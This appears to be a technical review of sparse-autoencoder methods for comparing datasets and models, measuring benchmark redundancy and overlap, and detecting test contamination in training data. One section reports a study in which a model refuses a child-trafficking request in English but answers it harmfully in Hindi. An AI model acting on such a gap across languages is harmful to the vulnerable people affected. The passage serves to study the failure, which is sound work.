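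One way to find differences between two datasets is to compare how often each feature fires in each. A language model then relabels the 200 features whose frequencies differ most and summarizes them in up to ten hypotheses. A second language model checks each hypothesis against the texts. In a comparison with nine other leading models, Grok-4's answers clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often and invited further interaction 46 points more often.

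Jiang and colleagues compared the SAE method with giving a language model pairs of answers and asking for differences. The SAE method found larger differences on average and used between half and one-eighth as many tokens. It saves more tokens when one collection appears in many comparisons, because it processes that collection only once.

The toolkit also looks for pairs of features that occur together unexpectedly often. If features $i$ and $j$ fire on shares $p_i$ and $p_j$ of the documents, and both fire on a share $p_{ij}$, the score is

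$$\text{NPMI} = \frac{\log\big(p_{ij}/(p_i p_j)\big)}{-\log p_{ij}}.$$

The normalized pointwise mutual information of two features is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. If two features each fire on 20 of 1,000 documents, and 10 of those documents are the same, it is about 0.70. Jiang and colleagues keep pairs with high scores but dissimilar labels, to avoid obvious findings such as "dog" with "pet". As a test, they hid 10 texts with planted correlations, including Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 others. The SAE method recovered the correlations, while a language model found them for some orderings of the texts but not others.

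A dictionary of this size has about 2.1 billion feature pairs, so some will score highly by chance or because of bad labels. Jiang and colleagues therefore had a language model relabel and check the pairs they found, and they expect users to also read the matching documents.

Their best example comes from the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts occurred together with a "hope" feature in the responses, because many solutions to mathematics problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". A language model searching the same data missed the pattern.

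The reader could show only that the pattern was in the data. To test whether Tulu 3 had learned it, Jiang and colleagues wrote new prompts that varied the suspected triggers. The model produced the sentence even when answering some programming questions, if they had several parts and involved a character. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model, never produced it.

Users clustering texts can keep only the features relevant to their question. Jiang and colleagues grouped 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems using 500 features related to step-by-step reasoning. The groups differed in how the solutions were written, such as whether they used "first" and "then" or "so" and "since". Clustering with ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, such as money or travel.

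The SAE groups were less distinct, however. When a language model assigned solutions to groups using only the groups' descriptions, it matched the original grouping for 55 to 75% of the solutions in each SAE group. For the groups based on ordinary embeddings, it matched 42% in one group and at least 94% in the other two.

The toolkit can also search for texts that have a property rather than texts that discuss it. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding returned a text about corrupted memory, while the SAE method returned one that repeated the same French phrase. Across six collections, the SAE method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. It did best on texts similar to the chatbot conversations that Goodfire had trained the SAE on. Combining it with ordinary embeddings worked better than either alone.

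### Whether a language model can do the same

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (February 2026), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues challenged the claim that SAEs find better differences between models. They had a language model list the differences between each pair of answers, grouped similar differences automatically, and had the model summarize each group. They also improved the SAE method by letting the reader see the prompt along with the answer.

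Kempf and colleagues also criticized the earlier measure of success, which was based on the difference in frequency. If a hypothesis applies to a share $f$ of answer pairs and identifies the right model with accuracy $a$ when it applies, its score is $f(2a-1)$. A hypothesis that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right scores 0.1, the same as one that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time. They therefore reported frequency and accuracy separately, using 500 prompts held out from both methods.

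In three comparisons, the two methods performed similarly on both measures, and other language models rated their hypotheses as similarly interesting. The methods differed mainly in their level of description. When a new version of Gemini used more tables, the language-model method described tables, while the SAE method described the pipe and hyphen characters that produce them. The SAE method was better at pointing out increased mathematical notation.

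The SAE comparison missed a much larger change in a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, whose answers shortened from an average of 496 tokens to 68. The toolkit's embedding records whether a feature fires in a text, not how often, which makes changes in length hard to detect. A language model is therefore the better default for comparing two models. An SAE is more attractive for repeated comparisons, where its lower cost matters, or for finding small differences in wording and format.

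Neither method worked on a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its users were women. The assumption almost never showed in the model's answers to ordinary prompts, so reading those answers could not have exposed it. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals might have revealed it, which is a reason to use features from the model itself.

### Safe-SAIL's database of safety features

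In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a database for this kind of inspection. It contains explanations of 1,758 features from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct related to pornography, politics, violence and terror. The researchers found these features using 10,000 pairs of queries. Each pair has an original query and a version that a language model rewrote to remove the sensitive concept while changing as little else as possible. A feature that fires only on the original is more likely to respond to the concept than to length or style.

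The number of usable features depended heavily on the SAE's sparsity. In SAEs trained on the output of one MLP sublayer, the team found 366 safety features with $k = 20$, 1,160 with $k = 200$ and none with $k = 2{,}000$. The SAE with $k = 2{,}000$ had the smallest reconstruction error, so an SAE can reconstruct its input well and still be useless for a specialized subject.

To score an explanation of a feature, researchers often have a language model predict the feature's value on every token. Weng and colleagues instead split each text into eight segments and asked the model only whether the feature fires in each. This cut the number of generated tokens by about 55%, and the new scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the old ones. The explanations are rough, with an average correlation between predicted and actual values of only 0.33 for the best of the three models used to write them.

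In one case study, Weng and colleagues gave the model a request about selling a child for sex, in English and in Hindi. The model refused in English but gave a harmful answer in Hindi. Several features for trafficking and sexual violence were weaker on the Hindi prompt, and one fell from 0.62 to zero. They conclude that the model didn't understand these concepts in Hindi.

That conclusion is too strong, because an inactive feature doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. The features may be specific to English, like the one for "living room". In another experiment, the team asked the model about 20 pornographic websites and found three features that tended to fire when it recognized one. These features barely fired for OnlyFans, yet the model still identified it as an adult site with high confidence.

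Steering could help test whether the trafficking features' weakness on Hindi prompts causes the failure. That weakness would be a plausible cause if amplifying the features on those prompts restored refusals without making the model refuse harmless Hindi requests. Weng and colleagues steered with a few features and saw some of the expected changes in behavior, but they describe these tests as preliminary.

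## Measuring how redundant a benchmark is

Many questions in a benchmark may test the same thing. *Qwen-Scope* gives the example of two problems from the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. One is to find the percentage of someone's spools of thread that are blue, and the other the percentage of someone's socks that are red. A model that solves one will usually solve the other, so including both does little to separate good models from bad ones. Developers who frequently test new checkpoints could save computation by dropping such questions, if they knew how many they could remove.

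### Redundancy measured by rankings

The direct method ranks a panel of models on the full benchmark and again on a random subset of its questions, then compares the two rankings. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (2025) used this idea for models that also process images. The Qwen team compares the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, here calculated over pairs of models. Suppose four models score 80, 70, 60 and 50% on the full benchmark and 78, 72, 52 and 58% on a subset. Only the last two models swap places, so five of the six pairs keep their order, one reverses, and $\tau = 5/6 - 1/6 \approx 0.67$.

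A single subset may be lucky, so $\tau_n$ is the average over random subsets of $n$ questions. The performance redundancy of a benchmark $\mathcal{D}$ with $N$ questions is the average of $\tau_n$ over all subset sizes:

$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\tau_n.$$

A high value means that small subsets are enough to rank the models well. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) gives three points on such a curve for a benchmark of 899 questions. Ranking the top ten models on random halves, balanced by discipline, gave an average $\tau$ of 0.89, so two or three of the 45 pairs of models changed order. $\tau$ was 0.93 with 70% of the questions and 0.97 with 90%.

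The method takes a lot of computation because every model has to answer every question. For 26 models and the 26,529 questions of SuperGPQA, that is about 690,000 answers. Developers can reuse the stored scores for each subset, so the subsets add almost no computation, although the Qwen team describes each one as needing further evaluations. If a benchmark already has published question-by-question results for many models, measuring its performance redundancy takes little computation. The amount of computation is therefore a concern mainly for new benchmarks.

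### A substitute computed from features

The Qwen team's substitute needs only one model with an SAE. It runs each question through the model once and records which SAE features fire on the last token. The benchmark's feature footprint $F(\mathcal{D})$ is the set of features recorded for at least one question.

The coverage curve replaces the ranking curve. For a random subset $S$ of $n$ questions, the expected coverage is

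$$c_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|F(S)|}{|F(\mathcal{D})|}\right],$$

the share of the whole footprint that the subset activates on average. If coverage rises quickly, later questions mostly activate features that earlier ones already did. The average of $c_n$ over all sizes, or the area under the curve, summarizes this in one number.

The area alone can't distinguish a benchmark that activates 1,000 features from one of the same size that activates 2,000, if both curves have the same shape. The Qwen team therefore multiplies it by $N/|F(\mathcal{D})|$, which gives the feature redundancy:

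$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{N}{|F(\mathcal{D})|}\times\frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_N}{N} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_N}{|F(\mathcal{D})|}.$$

Two toy benchmarks of three questions show how this works.

| Features of the three questions | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $c_3$ | Area | Correction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {1,2}, {1,3} | 2/3 | 8/9 | 1 | 23/27 | 3/3 | 23/27, about 0.85 |
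| {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/6 | 1/3 |

In the first benchmark, $c_2$ is 8/9 because two of the three possible pairs of questions cover all three features, while the pair of identical questions covers only two.

The score also has an exact form that needs no sampling. If feature $j$ fires on $m_j$ questions, adding up its chance of appearing in a subset of each size gives

$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{N+1}{|F(\mathcal{D})|}\times \text{average of } \frac{m_j}{m_j+1}.$$

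In the first toy benchmark, the features fire on 3, 2 and 1 questions, so the average of $m_j/(m_j+1)$ is 23/36 and the score is again 23/27. Since $m_j/(m_j+1)$ lies between 1/2 and 1, the shape of the coverage curve can change the score by at most a factor of two. The rest of the variation comes from the number of questions per feature in the footprint. The score can exceed 1, so it is useful for ranking benchmarks but not as a percentage of questions to drop.

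### The test on 17 benchmarks

The Qwen team computed both scores for 17 benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, code, multilingual ability and in-context reasoning. The panel consisted of 26 pre-trained checkpoints that differed in training length and data mixture. The two scores ranked the benchmarks similarly, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.85.

The correlation is strong, but it comes from only 17 benchmarks. If they were independent, a 95% interval would run from about 0.6 to 0.95. They aren't, since MMLU-Redux, for example, is a corrected sample of MMLU, and MMMLU is a translation of MMLU. The team doesn't say which model, layer or SAE produced the footprints, and nobody outside the team seems to have tested the score.

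The choice of panel matters too. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables, derives a formula for how well a ranking from $N$ test units matches the true one. The expected $\tau$ is the average over model pairs of

$$\operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{|\Delta|\sqrt{N}}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the true gap between two models, $\sigma$ is the noise in a model's score on one unit, and the function erf rises from 0 towards 1. The units in *STRABLE* are whole datasets, but the same reasoning applies to questions. Large gaps and low noise make a ranking stable with few questions.

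Checkpoints from early and late in training probably differ widely in score. Models from one developer also tend to fail on the same questions, which Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, attribute to shared architectures and training data. If a subset happens to be hard, all their scores fall together and their order changes little. A benchmark may therefore look more redundant with this panel than it would with leading models from several companies. The panel does suit the Qwen team's intended use, which is ranking models during development with little compute.

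### Whether benchmark size explains the correlation

Both scores tend to rise with the number of questions, so they could agree even if features said nothing about rankings. On the performance side, the reliability of a subset depends mostly on how many questions it has, not on what share of the benchmark it is. In Ling and colleagues' analysis, the typical error of a score estimated from $k$ of $N$ questions is proportional to

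$$\sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k(N-1)}}.$$

Keeping 10% of the questions gives a factor of 0.095 for a benchmark of 1,000 questions and 0.030 for one of 10,000, so the same percentage cut affects the larger benchmark about a third as much.

Rankings behave similarly. Suppose two models are 2 percentage points apart, each answers about half the questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Adapting the *STRABLE* formula to subsets of a fixed benchmark gives a performance redundancy of about 0.62 with 1,000 questions and 0.91 with 10,000, even though the questions in the larger benchmark are no more alike.

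A benchmark's feature footprint grows more slowly than its number of questions, because a new question mostly activates features that earlier questions already activated. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) found that roughly ten thousand prompts activated more than 99% of the features in several SAEs on a model's first layer. Once the footprint stops growing, doubling the number of questions doubles the feature score, even if every new question is different.

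The Qwen team answers that the correlation holds across benchmarks of very different sizes. GSM8K has 1,319 questions and MMLU-Redux has 3,000, yet GSM8K is more redundant on both scores. SuperGPQA is far larger than either and has relatively low redundancy. Its footprint would have to be at least ten times the size of GSM8K's for it to score below GSM8K on the feature measure.

These cases show that size isn't the only influence, but it could still account for much of the correlation across all 17 benchmarks. Size is also a legitimate reason for a benchmark to be redundant, since a very large one can lose more questions. But counting questions doesn't require an SAE, so the features are worth computing only if they predict something that the count does not.

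The Qwen team could check this with its existing data by correlating the two scores while controlling for the number of questions. A better test would use samples of equal size. *BenchBrowser* (2026), a tool for checking what benchmarks measure, draws two independent samples of the same size from a benchmark and computes $\tau$ between the rankings they produce. Researchers could do this for all 17 benchmarks with 90 questions per sample, since even GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, and then measure each sample's footprint. If the benchmarks with larger footprints also had less repeatable rankings, developers could learn something from the features that benchmark size doesn't show.

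Such a test should also include a simpler measure of variety. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) selects varied questions using ordinary text embeddings, which need no SAE. If the spread of those embeddings predicted ranking stability equally well, there would be little reason to use SAE features for this purpose.

### What the footprint leaves out

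Reading features only at the last token leaves out much of what the model computed while processing the question. The last token can gather information from everything before it, but a Top-k SAE activates at most 50 or 100 features there, and many of them may concern the format. If every prompt in a benchmark ends with "Answer:", the features for that ending will fire on every question and make the benchmark look more redundant. Counting features on all tokens would avoid this, but a question's footprint would then grow with its length.

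The footprint also doesn't account for how strongly or how often a feature fires, so a feature that fires weakly on one question adds as much to $|F(\mathcal{D})|$ as one that fires strongly on thousands. Under Top-k, a feature near the cutoff may fire on one question but not on a similar one, so part of a large footprint may be accidental. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* discards features that fire on fewer than 20 prompts. Recomputing the 0.85 correlation with a similar minimum, adjusted for benchmark size, would show whether it depends on features that rarely fire.

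SAEs trained from different seeds learn partly different features, but this may matter less here than elsewhere because the score depends on how many features the prompts activate, not which ones. The choice of SAE still matters, because the share of features that a set of prompts activates varies widely with the SAE's layer, width and sparsity rule.

Varied features plausibly go with unstable rankings because models can have different strengths on different kinds of data, which *STRABLE* accounts for in an extended version of its formula. The more varied the data, the more the gap between two models changes from one sample to the next, and the more data a reliable ranking needs. But a ranking also depends on how far apart the models are, which a footprint doesn't measure. For example, a benchmark of highly varied questions that every model answers correctly would have low feature redundancy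 but be useless for ranking.

### Shortening a benchmark

A redundancy score suggests how many questions a benchmark can lose, but not which ones to drop. Choosing at random works surprisingly well. Ling and colleagues found that, across 70 benchmarks, a random 10% of the questions estimated a model's full score with an average error of 3.2 percentage points for text benchmarks and 5.5 for agent benchmarks, though occasionally a random subset was much less accurate.

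Their method, BestRand, reduces that risk by using scores from five inexpensive models. It draws a pool of questions four times as large as the desired subset, runs the models on the pool, and generates 128 random subsets from it. It keeps the subset on which the models' average scores are closest to their averages on the whole pool. With 10% of the questions, BestRand cut the average errors to 2.7 and 4.8 points. Methods that used no model scores generally had much larger errors.

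Other methods predict a model's full score from its answers to a subset of the questions. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) improved on existing methods by using a flexible regression and choosing questions that are informative but not repetitive. ("Feature" in their title means a benchmark question, not an SAE feature.) The gains disappear when very little data from earlier models is available. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) reports that many methods based on earlier models' answers get worse when new models outperform the old ones.

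A measure that needs no model scores would avoid that problem, which is the best argument for the Qwen team's approach. But BestRand still beat random subsets when Ling and colleagues used older models to choose the questions and newer ones to test them, with an average error of 1.7 points against 2.0. A developer who can run five small models will probably learn more from their answers than from a footprint.

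Redundant questions also have benefits. They reduce the noise in a score, as the Qwen team points out, and *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) notes that overlapping benchmarks protect against models tuned to one of them. A shortened benchmark is therefore better suited to frequent checks during training than to a final comparison.

### Finding gaps instead of repetition

Features can also help find what a benchmark fails to test. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) averages each feature's activation over all the tokens of a question, then adds up these averages across the benchmark. A feature's coverage is its total divided by the mean total for all features, so a coverage of 1 is average for that benchmark. Unlike the Qwen team's footprint, this measure uses the whole question and accounts for how strongly each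 feature activates.

They applied it to ten benchmarks, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Goodfire's SAE. Together, the benchmarks missed 314 features, including ones labeled as an assistant explaining its limitations or asking for more information. Nine of the ten each missed at least 30% of the SAE's features. Most of these gaps are harmless, since a mathematics test doesn't have to cover football. They therefore used a language model to pick out the missing features that seemed relevant to each benchmark's purpose.

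The results changed little when Bohacek and colleagues repeatedly removed a random 20% of the questions. With an SAE from a different model, Gemma 2 2B, they found similar themes but no exact match between features. In their SAE analysis of SWE-Bench, a test of software repair, compilation and computer security were among the least covered topics. This agrees with the benchmark's list of projects, since none of the twelve is a compiler or a security tool.

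Other findings are harder to believe. For a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the features missing from all ten benchmarks include one labeled "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry". One of the ten, MATH, contains many trigonometry problems, so either the label is wrong or other features represent the trigonometry in them. When a feature is missing, it is therefore worth searching the benchmark for the topic before writing new questions about it.

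## Measuring overlap between benchmarks, and between training and test data

Two benchmarks can overlap in three ways. They can contain the same items, as copies, paraphrases or translations. They can test the same skill with different items, like the thread and sock problems, which both ask for part of a total as a percentage. Or they can share only a topic or a format, such as multiple-choice questions about medicine. A training set can overlap with a benchmark in the same ways. Shared items are the most serious kind of overlap here, because a model trained on a test question may know the answer without being able to work it out.

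Feature scores mainly measure shared topic and format, because many features respond to a subject, a language or a style. The scores may also reflect a shared skill, but the tests of "reasoning features" described earlier suggest that features which seem to track a skill often respond to phrases that accompany it.

Comparing footprints (the sets of features that fire on at least one item) can't identify shared items, because a footprint doesn't record which features fired together. Suppose one benchmark has two questions that activate features {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and another has two that activate {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Both footprints are {1, 2, 3, 4}, but no question in one benchmark matches a question in the other.

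### One-way and min-normalized overlap

*Qwen-Scope* defines the one-way overlap of benchmark $\mathcal{A}$ with benchmark $\mathcal{B}$ as

$$\text{overlap}(\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{B}) = \frac{|F(\mathcal{A})\cap F(\mathcal{B})|}{|F(\mathcal{A})|},$$

the share of the first benchmark's features that also occur in the second. Swapping the benchmarks changes the result unless their footprints are the same size or share nothing. When the Qwen team needs one number per pair, it divides by the smaller footprint:

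$$\text{overlap}_{\min}(\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{B}) = \frac{|F(\mathcal{A})\cap F(\mathcal{B})|}{\min(|F(\mathcal{A})|,\,|F(\mathcal{B})|)}.$$

This min-normalized overlap is the larger of the two one-way values. It equals 1 when the larger footprint contains all of the smaller one.

The main example compares GSM8K's school math problems with MATH's harder competition problems. MATH contains 63% of GSM8K's features, and GSM8K contains 10% of MATH's. Both percentages describe the same shared features, so MATH must activate about 6.3 times as many features as GSM8K. If GSM8K activated 1,000 features, MATH would activate about 6,300, and the two would share 630.

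| Where the features occur | Number |
|---|---|
| Both benchmarks | 630 |
| Only GSM8K | 370 |
| Only MATH | 5,670 |
| Either benchmark | 6,670 |

The min-normalized overlap is 0.63. Bohacek and colleagues instead use the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared features by the number of features that appear in either benchmark. For these two benchmarks it would be 0.09, so whether they look similar depends largely on the choice of denominator.

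Part of the difference in footprint size probably comes from the number of questions. MATH's standard test set has 5,000 problems, almost four times as many as GSM8K's. A larger footprint also covers more of any other benchmark's footprint by chance. If footprints were random selections of features from a dictionary, a benchmark that activated 40% of the dictionary would cover about 40% of every other footprint. The Qwen team doesn't report the footprint sizes, so it is unclear how far 63% exceeds chance.

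It's also unclear how high the figure could realistically go, because a feature that fires on only one GSM8K question would often be missing even from a new set of GSM8K questions. The team could estimate the maximum by splitting GSM8K in half and measuring how much of one half's footprint the other half covers, then repeating the measurement with an equally large sample from MATH. MATH's 63% would be close to the maximum if the other half of GSM8K covered only 65%, but if it covered 95%, the two benchmarks would differ substantially.

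### Whether MATH can replace GSM8K

The Qwen team concludes that a suite containing MATH can drop GSM8K and still distinguish models almost as well. That depends on what the 37% of GSM8K's features that MATH lacks represent. Many may concern the everyday stories in which GSM8K sets its problems. The team argues that models are getting better at handling changes of story. If so, losing these features would matter little.

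Some of the missing features may also be irrelevant to mathematics. When Bohacek and colleagues had a language model judge which Llama features were relevant to each of ten benchmarks, it selected at most 34.5% of the features for any one benchmark. But Vectara, the factuality benchmark among the ten, activated more than 70% of them. By the model's judgment, then, roughly half or more of the features Vectara activated were irrelevant to it.

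However, details of a story can affect a model's answers. Bohacek and colleagues noticed that Qwen3-4B scored poorly on questions that activated a feature for foreign names. They gave it a logic problem about two characters, and it answered correctly in 80% of runs when the characters were unnamed but in 30% when they were named Omar and Mahmoud. With ten runs per version, the gap could be due to chance (*p* is about 0.07). Even so, a developer who drops questions that differ only in their stories could miss a weakness of this kind.

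The 63% may also overstate how well MATH covers GSM8K, because a feature that fires on hundreds of GSM8K questions counts as covered even if it fires on only one MATH problem. The figure also does not reflect difficulty. An early checkpoint may fail nearly every MATH problem but solve some GSM8K questions, so GSM8K would be better for ranking early checkpoints. A strong model solves almost all of GSM8K, so developers of such models can drop it regardless of how much its features overlap with MATH's.

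The best support for the team's advice is that GSM8K scores correlated strongly with scores on many other benchmarks, including some with little feature overlap. Dropping GSM8K would therefore probably change the team's rankings little, but mainly because GSM8K scores follow general ability, not because MATH contains most of GSM8K's features. The team could check this by ranking its models with and without GSM8K.

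### Whether overlapping benchmarks produce similar scores

The Qwen team tested the overlap measure on all 28 pairs of eight benchmarks. For each pair, it computed the min-normalized overlap and the correlation between the two benchmarks' scores across models. Across pairs, these two values had a Pearson correlation of 68.4% and a Spearman correlation of 60.7%, so benchmarks that shared more features tended to have more strongly correlated scores.

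General ability complicates the comparison. A model that has trained for longer does better on almost everything, so even unrelated benchmarks have correlated scores. The team therefore used partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities move together once a third is taken into account. With scores on MMLU as the third quantity, the partial correlation between benchmarks $i$ and $j$ is

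$$\rho_{ij\mid M} = \frac{\rho_{ij}-\rho_{iM}\,\rho_{jM}}{\sqrt{1-\rho_{iM}^2}\,\sqrt{1-\rho_{jM}^2}},$$

where $M$ stands for MMLU. The same number results from predicting each benchmark's scores from MMLU with a straight line, then correlating the two sets of prediction errors.

Suppose two benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.9 with MMLU. If their correlation with each other is 0.81, their partial correlation controlling for MMLU is zero, because general ability, as measured by MMLU, explains all of the correlation between them. If their correlation with each other is 0.95, only a little higher, the partial correlation is 0.74.

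Using these partial correlations to measure score similarity raised its match with feature overlap to 75.5% (Pearson) and 71.3% (Spearman). This is reasonable evidence that feature overlap reflects something more specific than general ability. However, MMLU is an imperfect measure of general ability, and many of the questions in MMLU-Pro, one of the benchmarks analyzed, come from it.

The 28 pairs also provide less evidence than 28 independent observations would. Each benchmark appears in seven pairs, so one benchmark with an unusual footprint or noisy scores affects a quarter of the data. Treating the pairs as independent gives 95% intervals of about 0.42 to 0.84 before the correction and 0.53 to 0.88 after it, which understate the real uncertainty.

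Three of the benchmarks in the analysis, MBPP, EvalPlus and MultiPL-E, test programming and draw on some of the same problems. EvalPlus adds stricter tests to problems from MBPP and another benchmark, HumanEval. MultiPL-E translates problems from both into other programming languages. Almost any measure of similarity would group the three together, so the team should check whether the correlation holds with only one of them included.

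A Mantel test would account for the dependence between pairs. It shuffles the benchmarks' names in one set of measurements, recomputes the correlation, and counts how often a shuffled assignment gives a correlation at least as high as the real one. Eight benchmarks allow 40,320 assignments, few enough to try them all. As with the redundancy score, ordinary text embeddings would be a useful baseline.

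### Finding data unlike the existing suite

The Qwen team suggests using low overlap to find benchmarks worth adding to a suite. It calls such a benchmark "out-of-distribution" (OOD). The term "OOD detection" usually refers more narrowly to deciding whether a single input differs from a model's training data.

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use SAEs to detect images that are unlike an image classifier's training data. They train a Top-k SAE on each of several layers and average the feature values of the training images in each class. For a new image, they compute the cosine similarity between its feature values and the average for the class that the classifier predicts. If the similarity, averaged over the layers, falls below a threshold, they treat the image as unfamiliar.

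With a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the method had an average AUC of 0.924 across eight unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven existing methods. With an older type of network, the two averages were almost equal, at 0.896 and 0.893. The method was better at recognizing images that differed greatly from ImageNet's. With the transformer, its AUC was 0.986 on handwritten digits but 0.726 on SSB-Hard, whose categories resemble ImageNet's. The SSB-Hard result was no better than that of the best existing method.

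This method keeps the strength of each feature and the combination of features on each item, both of which a benchmark footprint discards. Karmacharya and colleagues' results therefore don't validate the Qwen team's overlap score, and may not carry over to text. A benchmark with low overlap may test a new ability or only have an unusual format, so a developer still has to read some of its questions before adding it.

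### Why footprints can't reveal leaked questions

*Qwen-Scope* compares benchmarks with one another. It doesn't test whether benchmark questions have leaked into training data, a problem researchers call contamination. The overlap formula could be extended to a test $\mathcal{T}$ and a training corpus $\mathcal{C}$:

$$\text{overlap}(\mathcal{T}, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{|F(\mathcal{T})\cap F(\mathcal{C})|}{|F(\mathcal{T})|}.$$

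But a large corpus activates almost every feature, which brings the overlap close to 1 for any test. If a feature fires on a share $p$ of documents, the chance that it fires at least once in $N$ independent documents is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-Np}.$$

A feature that fires on one document in a million has a 95% chance of firing at least once in 3 million documents, and pretraining corpora contain far more documents than that.

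Almost none of the features in the Qwen-Scope SAEs are dead, so nearly every feature fired somewhere in the pretraining text used to train the SAEs. Any benchmark's overlap with that text, counted over all tokens, would therefore be close to 1, whether or not its questions had leaked. Much smaller collections of text can also activate nearly every feature. Together, the ten benchmarks that Bohacek and colleagues analyzed missed only about 1% of Llama's features.

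Requiring a stronger activation before counting a feature would help a little. *Less is Enough* (2026), which uses features to measure how well training data covers a task, counts only task-relevant features whose activation exceeds a fixed threshold. The set of counted features then grows more slowly as the corpus grows, but a large enough corpus will still contain a strong example of almost every feature.

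### Three repairs and a paraphrased question

A better score would have to detect paraphrases of test problems. In the thread problem from GSM8K, there are 15 light blue, 45 dark blue, 40 light green and 50 dark green spools, and the task is to find the percentage that are blue, which is 40%. Suppose a training set of a million documents contains this paraphrase: "A drawer holds 150 reels of cotton: 15 pale blue, 45 navy, 40 mint and 50 olive. What share is blue?"

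One fix is to compare how often features fire instead of whether they ever fire, as in the dataset comparisons described earlier. If a sewing feature fires on 200 other documents, the paraphrase raises the count to 201. This leak would be undetectable because the count would vary by about 14 between similar corpora by chance. A leak of all 1,319 GSM8K questions could be detectable. A feature that fires on 5% of them would fire on 66 more documents, but adding a new set of school word problems would raise the count by much the same amount.

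Another fix is to give rare features more weight. Search engines do this for words with the inverse document frequency, which is the logarithm of the number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. The sewing feature would have a weight of about 8.5, and a feature that fires on half of all documents would have 0.7. This would narrow the search to texts about sewing, but no dictionary of 65,000 features has a separate feature for each test question.

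The most promising fix is to compare the test question with each training passage separately. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for an SAE that activates 50 features on each text.

| Training text | Features shared with the thread problem | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 50 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrase about reels | 32 | 0.47 |
| Sock problem from MATH | 28 | 0.39 |
| Advertisement for a sewing machine | 8 | 0.09 |

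An exact copy is easy to find, but a similarity threshold low enough to catch heavier paraphrases would also catch new problems of the same type, so a person or a language model would have to read the candidates. The developer would also have to divide long documents into passages and use features from every token, because the features at the last token of a web page contain little information about a question in the middle.

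This amounts to a search with feature embeddings like those of Jiang and colleagues. The features have readable labels, so an auditor could see why two texts matched. No one seems to have published a test of SAE features for finding benchmark questions in training data, so it is unknown whether this search would find more leaks than an ordinary embedding search. The closest work, *CANARY* (2026), uses an SAE to detect contaminated fine-tuning from changes in a model's activations, but it does not compare test questions with training texts.

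### Searching the training data directly

The standard method is to search for long n-grams, or sequences of n words, that appear in both the test and the training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, called a test example "dirty" if it shared any sufficiently long n-gram with a training document. This causes false alarms when, for example, a test passage and a training document quote the same line from a book.

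Developers still use versions of this method in 2026. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) looks for matches of 8 to 13 tokens and removes a document only if the matching strings occur fewer than 10 times in the corpus. This avoids removing documents over common phrases, but it would also miss a test question copied onto ten or more pages. *IronLLM* (2026) checks pretraining data with 5-grams weighted by rarity and fine-tuning data with an embedding search.

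Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made exact matching practical for very large corpora by indexing 46 terabytes of text in *Infini-gram mini*. They split each test question into overlapping 50-character strings and called it dirty if at least 80% of the strings occurred in a corpus. In one web crawl from early 2025, 5.5% of sampled GSM8K questions were dirty, and 7.8% of the questions in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, were dirty in another. For MMLU, the figure reached 27.7% in an older, filtered corpus. A language model checked the dirty questions in that corpus and found the correct answer alongside most of them. These rates are for public web text, which a developer may filter before training.

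None of these string matches would catch the paraphrase about reels. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) had already pointed out this weakness, and Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured it in the public training data of Olmo 3. They embedded all of the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data, took the passages closest to each test question, and had a language model judge whether each passage was a semantic duplicate, meaning a training item from which a model could learn to solve the test item, even if the wording differs.

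They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. No standard method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. The embedding search wasn't sufficient without the judge, because even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, only 60 to 85% were duplicates.

These figures don't mean that most of the questions leaked. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the matching training text was another function that does so, a common exercise that any large collection of code will contain. Much of what Spiesberger and colleagues call soft contamination is therefore training text that involves the same skill as a benchmark question but doesn't contain the question itself.

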